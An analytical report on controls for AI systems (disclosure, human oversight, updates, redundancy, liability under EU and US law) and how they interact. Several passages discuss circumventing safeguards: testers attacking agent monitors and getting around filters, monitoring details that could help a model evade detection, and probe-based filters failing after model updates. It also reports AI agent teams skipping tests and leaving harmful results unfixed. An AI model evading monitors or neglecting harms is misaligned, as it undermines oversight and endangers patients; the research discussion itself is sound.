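Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had already proposed an answer to some of these objections in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They treat disclosure as one part of an approach they call "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their models and independent evaluators check it. Whistleblower protections let employees expose what a company leaves out. Regulators then learn from reports of harm what the tests missed, and can often act under existing laws.

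On this view, a disclosure can be useful even if the public never reads it, as long as an evaluator or regulator does. The argument is persuasive, but it makes the benefit depend on other institutions. New York required independent audits and gave an agency the power to enforce the law, yet weak enforcement and employers' discretion over scope left most of the outcome unknown. Neither paper claims that publication is enough by itself, and the two disagree less than they seem to, because Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, co-wrote both.

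### Has disclosure led to improvements?

Disclosure itself shows the clearest measured change. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Transparency Index, the average score rose by 21 points on the same 100 questions. Companies had begun to submit their own reports, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Some of this was minor. For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. But several also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

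In 2025, companies gained an average of 9.7 points between the draft and final scores, mostly by clarifying or adding to their disclosures. Scoring seems to make companies disclose more, at least during the scoring process. The scores of all six companies included in all three editions rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but new questions make the 2025 fall hard to interpret, and none of these figures measures whether the models became safer.

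There is better evidence that faults get fixed when developers give skilled testers private access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. A researcher from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their filters. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

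These cases show that outsiders can find faults a developer has missed, but not how much the success rate of attacks fell afterwards. The testers also had far more access than a reader of a published report.

### What incident reports could add

Some faults cause harm too rarely for any one organisation to notice. Suppose a widely used medical model has a fault that seriously harms one patient in 5,000. A hospital that uses it on 1,000 patients a year would see a case about once every five years and would probably blame chance. If 50 such hospitals reported their cases to one body, it would receive about ten reports a year, enough for someone to notice a pattern. If the hospitals reported only a tenth of their cases, it would receive about one report a year.

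Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system of this kind for AI, but there seems to be no study of whether reporting AI incidents has reduced harm. The number of reports would be a misleading measure, because a new system that works well will collect more reports even if harm is falling. The time between the first injury and the repair would be a better measure.

AI developers publish rather little information that would help control risk. In the Transparency Index, companies met an average of 43% of the criteria on monitoring after release, which include whether they disclose major security incidents and cases of misuse.

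Detailed public accounts of failures can also help other developers. After reading Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code bug, another company could test what its own agent remembers after an hour's pause. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies learn from each other this way.

### Warning defenders without helping attackers

Some disclosures are dangerous if they come too early. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the developer privately, and the two agree on a date for publishing the details so that the developer can prepare a fix first. The PHP leak disrupted such a plan.

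Too much secrecy also leaves users unable to protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. A developer with no deadline can keep postponing the repair, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime, as a second team did with PHP. A fixed deadline limits the delay, and a short public warning that names the affected feature but not the method of attack can protect users before a fix is ready.

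AI models complicate this procedure. An attack that works on one company's model may work on others, so the finder may need to warn several developers at once. If a model's weights are public, it may never become safe to publish the attack, because the developer can't fix every copy. Researchers also need a safe harbour, a promise that the developer won't take legal action against people who test its models in good faith. Without one, some may not report what they find.

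Companies sometimes cite security as a reason to publish less. Google declined to tell Wan and colleagues how much computing power it had used, saying that attackers could combine the figure with other details to work out how it builds its models. Google also cited trade secrets in the same answer, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more. Yet Google and Anthropic both described their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the index's point for that disclosure. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

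Charnock and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of detail about the models that developers use internally. The public would get a summary, such as what kinds of monitoring a company uses and whether it has tested that monitoring by trying to defeat it. Regulators and trusted testers would get the specifics, which, if published, could help an intruder, or a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, avoid detection. Some information could become public after a delay.

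This arrangement protects sensitive details, but it leaves customers with less information for choosing between products. It also relies heavily on the few people who see the full account. If they lack the time or authority to act on a problem, nobody else will know about it.

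## Whether the controls reduce legal liability

A control can affect an organisation's legal position in three ways. It can meet a legal duty, such as a requirement for human oversight. If someone is harmed, it can help the organisation defend a claim by showing that reasonable care was taken. It also creates records, and the person suing may eventually obtain and use them, including any account of safeguards that a regulator can see. For example, a hospital that logs every software warning may meet a record-keeping duty, but a patient who sues may use the same log to prove that staff ignored a warning.

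Nobody seems to have compared claims against organisations that use these controls with claims against similar organisations that don't. Many disputes settle privately, so published rulings are a poor sample of all disputes. Most of the evidence is therefore the wording of statutes and a few individual rulings, which show how a court can reason but not how often defendants win.

Some of the main European rules have also not started to apply:

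| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions about people | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notices about AI use and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight of AI in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
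| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Older guidance, such as the hospital compliance guide *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), gives August 2026. The guide cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, so many hospitals probably needed the delay.

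### Oversight that exists only on paper

The AI Act divides the oversight duty between the provider, which develops or sells a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking such duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

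Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires human overseers to be capable of oversight, not just present. A regulator can easily check that a hospital named and trained a reviewer, but not whether that reviewer would catch an error. The experiments on reviewers show that a named and trained reviewer can still be poor at catching errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set a clear standard for "effective" oversight.

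An organisation chart is weak evidence of human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* states that a deployer should be able to show who reviews the outputs, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records don't show what share of errors the reviewer catches, which a deployer could measure by planting test errors in the outputs.

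Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that this limits people's rights whenever a human is involved, and that a similar exclusion in a proposed AI liability law would have given companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in February 2025. European data protection authorities have tried to close the gap in the GDPR with guidance that requires the reviewer to have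 the authority and competence to change the decision.

Baum and Laux argue that the two laws call for different human roles. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring that no decision be made without a person, while Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the system. A supervisor who watches a stream of automatic loan refusals might satisfy Article 14, but each refusal would still be fully automated. A clerk who must click "approve" on every refusal, without the information or authority to do anything else, would probably satisfy neither law.

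The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

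Under the ruling, having a person at the end of a process doesn't necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22. A vendor whose score nearly always determines the outcome could be responsible for an automated decision even if its customer employs a reviewer. The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful, and it left the German court to apply the test to the facts.

Making a human responsible for supervising a system doesn't always protect the company from liability for injuries. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, which relied on an attentive driver. The jury assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, though the verdict doesn't bind other courts.

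### Updates that need a new approval

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that an update requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification. This means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment, and that it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates.

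Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the software to choose staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the past year's applications or lower its shortlist cutoff, which requires no new code, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview.

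A provider can reduce this uncertainty by describing planned changes in the first assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts such changes for systems that keep learning. The general definition also excludes planned changes, so a provider could probably cover monthly retraining by describing the data, the tests and the acceptable range of results. Schnurr observes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make that assessment.

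The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed version of this approach, based on a law passed in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device, setting out the changes it intends, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a scan-reading program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release a new version only if it still catches at least 90% of tumours. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that meet this threshold without asking again, but the plan doesn't cover versions that fall below it.

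This makes it quicker to update a device lawfully, but it does little to prevent lawsuits. Most AI devices reach the American market by showing that they are similar to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this kind of clearance generally leaves patients free to sue under state law.

Approving each system separately can also miss faults that arise between systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm limits on the ward. The first program's vendor recalibrates it within the approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm was tested with the old scores, so it may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

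The rules can also discourage useful updates. If a hospital substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Retraining a model on local patients might improve its forecasts but also make the hospital responsible for a new conformity assessment. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply can stay outside most of them until its design changes significantly. A vendor may therefore have a legal reason to avoid changing an old design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030.

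### Paying for a harmful or missing update

Compliance with the AI Act doesn't settle who compensates an injured person. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from their defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it expressly includes software. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, instead of after 9 December as the original text had said.

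Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills as of June 2026. An injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, so the new rules may in practice start later in countries that miss the deadline. Products sold earlier stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification can bring an old product under the new ones.

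Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company can therefore be liable for shipping a faulty update or for leaving a dangerous flaw unrepaired.

A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. For example, a scan-reading program that catches 85% of tumours doesn't become defective when its maker releases one that catches 88%. If the injured person failed to install a safety update the maker offered, a court may reduce the compensation. The Directive excludes free and open-source software, such as PHP, that is supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable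 for it.

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it needs records to do so, such as test results for each release. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the Directive to lead to more claims.

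### Answering for what a system says

The transparency duties now in force are fairly narrow. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the marking duty applies to some older systems only from 2 December 2026. When the high-risk rules apply, deployers will also have to tell people if a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them, but none of these notices excuses a wrong answer.

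The best-known ruling on responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

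Air Canada suggested its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care and giving false information to someone who then relies on it and loses money. It awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees.

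The link to the correct page did not protect Air Canada from liability. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. That view is sensible, since most participants in the experiment on source links never opened one. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how it had built or checked the chatbot. A company with test records and a prominent, specific warning might do better, but it would still have to explain why a customer should have doubted a clear answer.

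A company can also become liable for what it says about its controls. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold Texas hospitals software for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably misleading, and it settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. By the earlier rule for clean records, supporting such a claim with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 outputs without a severe error. Vague statements are legally safer than precise figures, which need data behind them, and this may help explain why so many developers' safety commitments are hard to test.

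Explanations carry a similar risk. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, and a fluent but unfaithful explanation from a language model presumably wouldn't either.

Some companies may lack the information to make an accurate statement. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at an Italian bank on hiring software built around another company's language model. The firm that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's supplier may not reveal enough about training or testing for the firm to prove that the system complies. The employer then also has less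 information for overseeing the system.

### Backups and ignored warnings

Few laws require redundancy. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust but does not require them. Article 14 requires two qualified people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Where no such rule applies, liability usually depends on whether a reasonable organisation would have had a backup.

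An American case from 1932, *The T.J. Hooper*, shows that common practice doesn't settle that question. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owners liable. In a later case the same judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

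cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a second model would cut the risk of a harmful missed tumour from 4 in 10,000 scans to 3 in 10,000, and each miss does $200,000 of harm. The second model would prevent an average of $20 of harm per scan, so a hospital that refuses to pay $5 per scan for it looks careless. If the two models make nearly all the same mistakes and the risk falls only to 3.9 in 10,000, the benefit is $2 per scan and the hospital can reasonably refuse. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but measuring how often the models fail on the same scans could affect whether a backup counts as reasonable care.

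Ignoring a backup system's warning is usually worse for the defendant than having no backup, because the warning shows that the organisation could have known about the danger. In an online experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three quarters sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with a little over half if there was no AI. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms. They were not real jurors, but the result suggests that a hospital should record its system's false alarms as well as its correct warnings.

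A warning can also create a new duty. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Once that rule applies, an unread alert about a recurring fault could lead to a fine as well as a lawsuit.

Organisations may try to pass the cost to a vendor by contract. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a clause under which the vendor pays if its human backup fails. The customer breaks even on average if the payment equals the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If the loss is €100,000 and the customer can prove half of all failures, the vendor must pay €200,000. If the customer checks the work with an AI built on the same base model as the vendor's, shared errors might cut the chance of proof to 40%, which would raise the required payment to €250,000.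 Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no ruling in which a court accepted maintaining human skills as sufficient reason for such a payment.

### A hospital sued over a missed tumour

Imagine a hospital in an EU country uses AI to read lung scans in 2029. The AI clears a patient's scan and a radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original image. The patient sues the software's maker under the Product Liability Directive and the hospital for negligence under national law. The AI Act gives the patient no right to compensation, though a breach of it may help show that the hospital was careless.

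| Control | Records that would help the hospital | Records that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The radiologist had enough time and caught most seeded errors | The radiologist approved the scan in eight seconds |
| Updating | The hospital was still testing a new version released that week | A safety update had waited a year |
| Transparency | The hospital had published an accurate miss rate and acted on it | A leaflet promised that the AI would not miss tumours |
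| Redundancy | A second model also cleared the scan | A second model flagged the tumour and nobody looked |

The oversight log might not exist by the time the patient sues. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but the patient learned of the tumour after fourteen months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could no longer show how carefully the radiologist had worked. Where data protection law allows, the hospital could solve this by keeping logs until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, but it would also keep the record of the eight-second approval, which could help the patient's case.

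The update records could shift blame between the defendants. If the maker offered a version that fixed a known fault and the hospital didn't install it, the maker's position improves and the hospital's worsens. If the hospital installed an update promptly and the update caused the miss, the reverse is true. American federal courts don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence, so a hospital there has less reason to delay repairing the system after an injury.

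An accurate miss rate helps the hospital's defence only if the hospital acted on it. If the hospital knew that the AI missed 12% of tumours and still gave radiologists only 20 seconds a scan, the patient's lawyer would use the figure against it. A second model's agreement is also weak evidence if the two models tend to make the same errors.

A careless hospital can avoid liability for delaying treatment if the delay made too little difference to the patient's chances. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a patient's cancer treatment and cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. Britain's highest court rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived long term even without the delay. Some other countries, including France, compensate patients for a lost chance. Keeping logs or adding a second model would not change which rule applies.

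Over many patients, the number of successful claims depends on how many people are injured and how often an injured person wins:

successful claims = injuries × share of injuries that lead to a successful claim

Suppose the hospital would normally injure ten patients by missing tumours and lose 30% of the possible claims, which is three. A control that works reduces the injuries to six, but its records help more patients prove their case, so the hospital loses 40% of the possible claims, or 2.4 on average. It would lose more claims than before only if the records raised the share above 50%. A reviewer who approves everything prevents no injuries but leaves the same kind of records, so the hospital would lose four claims instead of three.

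## How the controls affect one another

In the lawsuit over the missed tumour, a second model's warning hurt the hospital's case because nobody had looked at it. The hospital had paid for redundancy but lacked the oversight that would have made it useful. Controls can also interfere with one another, for example when an update makes reviewers' experience of the old version misleading.

Two controls might each remove 100 errors when used alone. If they remove 200 together, their effects add up. If they remove 120, they largely substitute for each other, since adding the second control removes only 20 more errors. If they remove only 80, they conflict. Researchers have tested few combinations directly, so some of the answers rest on arithmetic.

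### A second model and a reviewer

The two models that tend to err on the same cases each make 345 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and they share 126 of those errors. When both models are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so those 126 cases look like the ones both get right. The models disagree on 438 cases, 219 where only the first is wrong and 219 where only the second is.

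An organisation could send a person only the disagreements. If that person settles 80% of them correctly:

errors left = shared errors + disagreements × share the reviewer gets wrong = 126 + 438 × 0.2 ≈ 214

Neither control does this well alone. The second model doesn't reduce errors without a reviewer, because picking at random between two equally accurate models still leaves 345 errors on average. A reviewer working without the second model has to check all 10,000 outputs. If they catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 4% of correct outputs, as in the earlier example, they would leave 138 errors and add 386, for a total of 524. The same reviewer would settle 78% of the disagreements between the models correctly, because the model they are checking is wrong in half of those cases, compared with one in 29 of all outputs. In this example, then, combining redundancy and oversight reduces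 errors by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The 80% may be optimistic, since 250 of the 438 disagreements are hard for both models and may be hard for people too. If a reviewer could only guess on those 250 but got the rest right, the total would be 251, still well below 345.

Even a perfect reviewer would leave the 126 shared errors uncorrected, because they never reach review. The only way to find them is to check some of the cases on which the models agree. About 1.3% of those cases are wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 13 errors. Correcting them would make little difference, but we can use the sample to estimate how many errors the models share.

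### Updates that make two models more alike

An update can change how many errors two models share without changing the accuracy of either. This might happen if both suppliers switch to the same base model, or if a hospital retrains both models on the same year of records.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by each model | 345 | 345 |
| Errors they share | 126 | 250 |
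| Disagreements sent to the reviewer | 438 | 190 |
| Disagreements settled wrongly | 88 | 38 |
| Total errors left | 214 | 288 |

Errors rise by about a third, yet every figure a manager is likely to watch looks the same or better. Each model passes its accuracy test, and the reviewer has less than half as much work as before. An update that improved both models could also leave more errors. If each model's errors fell to 300 but the two models shared 250 of them, 270 errors would be left, compared with 214 before the update.

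So updating can conflict with redundancy, and testing each model separately won't reveal the conflict. Checking the sample of cases on which the models agree would reveal it, because the errors in 1,000 such cases would rise from about 13 to about 25. That rise is roughly twice what chance would typically produce, so a smaller sample could easily miss it.

### Safety filters built for the old model

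Some safety filters judge whether a text is harmful by reading the protected model's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers. If an update to the model changes what those numbers mean, the filters may stop working.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the representations inside two small Qwen models, then shifted the representations without retraining the classifiers. Before the shift, the classifiers ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. After a shift that the paper describes as 2% of the representation's length, this fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

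Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%. Someone monitoring confidence could easily miss that the filter had stopped working.

But these experiments involved no real updates, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may change representations differently. The shifts may also be larger than 2%, because the paper's formula adds random noise separately to each of about 900 numbers. Noise of 0.02 in each number produces a combined shift of about 0.6 in a representation whose length is 1.

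Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining these classifiers with every model update. At a minimum, developers should test them after each update. A few hundred labelled comments would be enough to detect a drop to chance accuracy. A filter that reads only the text does not depend on the model in this way.

### Updates and people who learned the old version

Reviewers also adapt to a particular version of a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor, unaware of this, keeps trusting it for them.

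In a game that tested the idea, online workers decided whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could also pass the object to a solver that was always right and gain nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

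If blue squares make up 20 of every 100 objects, a worker who has learned this rule accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. In the extreme case, Marvin's accuracy then rises to 85% but all its remaining errors are new, on objects other than blue squares. A worker who keeps the old rule now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents.

In the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did worse than those who got no update when the update introduced new errors, but better when it only removed errors. They saw the result of each decision at once, so they could quickly relearn the pattern of its errors. A doctor may wait a month to find out whether a patient returned to hospital, so the harm could last longer in practice. On the other hand, the researchers chose a harsh penalty for mistakes, which makes bad updates look more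 harmful.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They retrained models that predict reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. All the retrained models ranked cases more accurately, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Routine retraining changes the data far less than this 25-fold increase, so it should cause fewer new errors.

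Developers can also train for compatibility by adding a penalty:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily during training. In tests on the same three tasks, the researchers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. An organisation might accept the larger loss if reviewers know the old version's weaknesses well, but doing so makes less sense if they never learned them.

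### Helping people notice what changed

People may not notice an update even when it changes what they see. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people used face recognition to identify historical photographs. The researchers switched between an old model that returned 378 candidates on average and a new one that returned about 20. Participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search and were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

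With the better model, people identified 63% of the true matches among the results, compared with 56% with the old one, and they were no more likely to accept a wrong match. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement. But these percentages count only matches the model had retrieved. In a separate test, the new model retrieved 76% of all matches and the old one retrieved 54%. If those rates also held in the experiment, people found roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old. A silent update can still help a great deal, although users who don't notice it have no reason to change which results they check.

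Announcing an update without details may not help much either. In a second study, ten regular users knew that a new model was available but not how it differed. Over two weeks they formed contradictory theories. Some thought the new model matched facial features better, and others thought the old one did.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested a more informative way to show users how an update had changed an AI. Their 280 participants corrected an AI's moves in a simple grid game, and the AI then changed its behaviour. Some participants watched the old and new versions play the same board on which they had made their corrections. Others watched them play a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most on it. When an update made the AI worse overall, participants who saw the contrasting board judged it correctly 72.7% of the time, compared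 with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking users which display they prefer would not have identified the better one.

The researchers used the game's true scores to choose the contrasting board. A developer who knew that an update was worse could withhold it. In practice, a developer can run both versions on past cases and show reviewers those where the answers changed, without knowing which answer is right. Nobody has shown that this works equally well, and the study's participants weren't experts.

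This approach could reduce the conflict between updating and oversight. It may also help with declines that reviewers tend to miss, as most physicians in the heart-sound experiment did.

### More checkers, less checking

Adding checkers can make each one check less. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams can be more effective but behave less ethically.

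*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why and identified diffusion of responsibility as one likely cause. In one task, Claude models built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They worked alone or in a team of one manager and eight coders. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

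Software built by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, about 35 for two others, and only 1 to 5 for the two weakest. The test included 28 sepsis patients, so a 59-point gap means missing 16 or 17 more of them. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

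Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software. They were also less likely to fix harmful results they found, often because the problem lay outside their assigned part. Single agents' average advantage across the models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. The AI that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

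Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, making every coder personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the software, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

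The experiment's safety score rewards caution, even to the point that software that treated every patient would score perfectly. All the agents were also Claude models. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the number of reviewers as a measure of safety.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about human organisations in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone secretly working for the attackers. Guards may also do less because they expect colleagues to act, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

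*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, showed that the effect of guards relying on colleagues depends on numbers that nobody had published. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by 15% or 5% of its current level for each added guard. The table shows the chance, calculated from these assumptions, that at least one guard succeeds.

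| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column, but adding a sixth is disastrous in one column and harmless in another. More guards can also make each guard more effective. Bunn points out that guards who feel hopelessly outgunned may run away, and that a larger force makes it possible to require at least two people for every critical task.

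Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and found that adding guards could make a force less effective because of insiders, especially when guards relied on their colleagues. The simulation assumes these effects exist, so it can't show how strong they are. Bunn recommended measuring them with mock attacks on real sites. An organisation that uses AI can run a cheaper equivalent by planting errors and comparing how many one, two and three reviewers catch.

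### Records that make the other controls testable

A change log lists what changed in a system and when. A version record, attached to each output, lists the versions of the model, instructions and other components that produced it. Together they help an organisation work out why errors are rising, though neither prevents errors directly.

If reviewers start correcting 5% of outputs instead of 3%, and the rise begins the day after an update, the update is the likely cause. If no change was logged, the cause is more likely to be drift or an unannounced change by a supplier. Running the same test questions every day can distinguish the two, because a supplier's change may alter the answers, but drift in patients or customers won't. When several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code, the log at least shows which versions to compare.

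The log has to cover more than the model. Abbas and colleagues point out that an answer may also depend on retrieved documents, stored memories, a safety policy and the rule that decides which model handles a request. They also note that a system short of computing capacity may switch off the component that checks its answers. An organisation could then lose redundancy when demand is highest, and it would need a record of skipped checks to find out.

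Abbas and colleagues propose reporting both how much work a system sends to people and how much its behaviour changes between versions. In the two-model example, the reviewer's caseload falls from 438 to 190 after the update. A fall that coincides with an update is a reason to check whether the models have become more alike, even if the lower caseload looks like good news in isolation.

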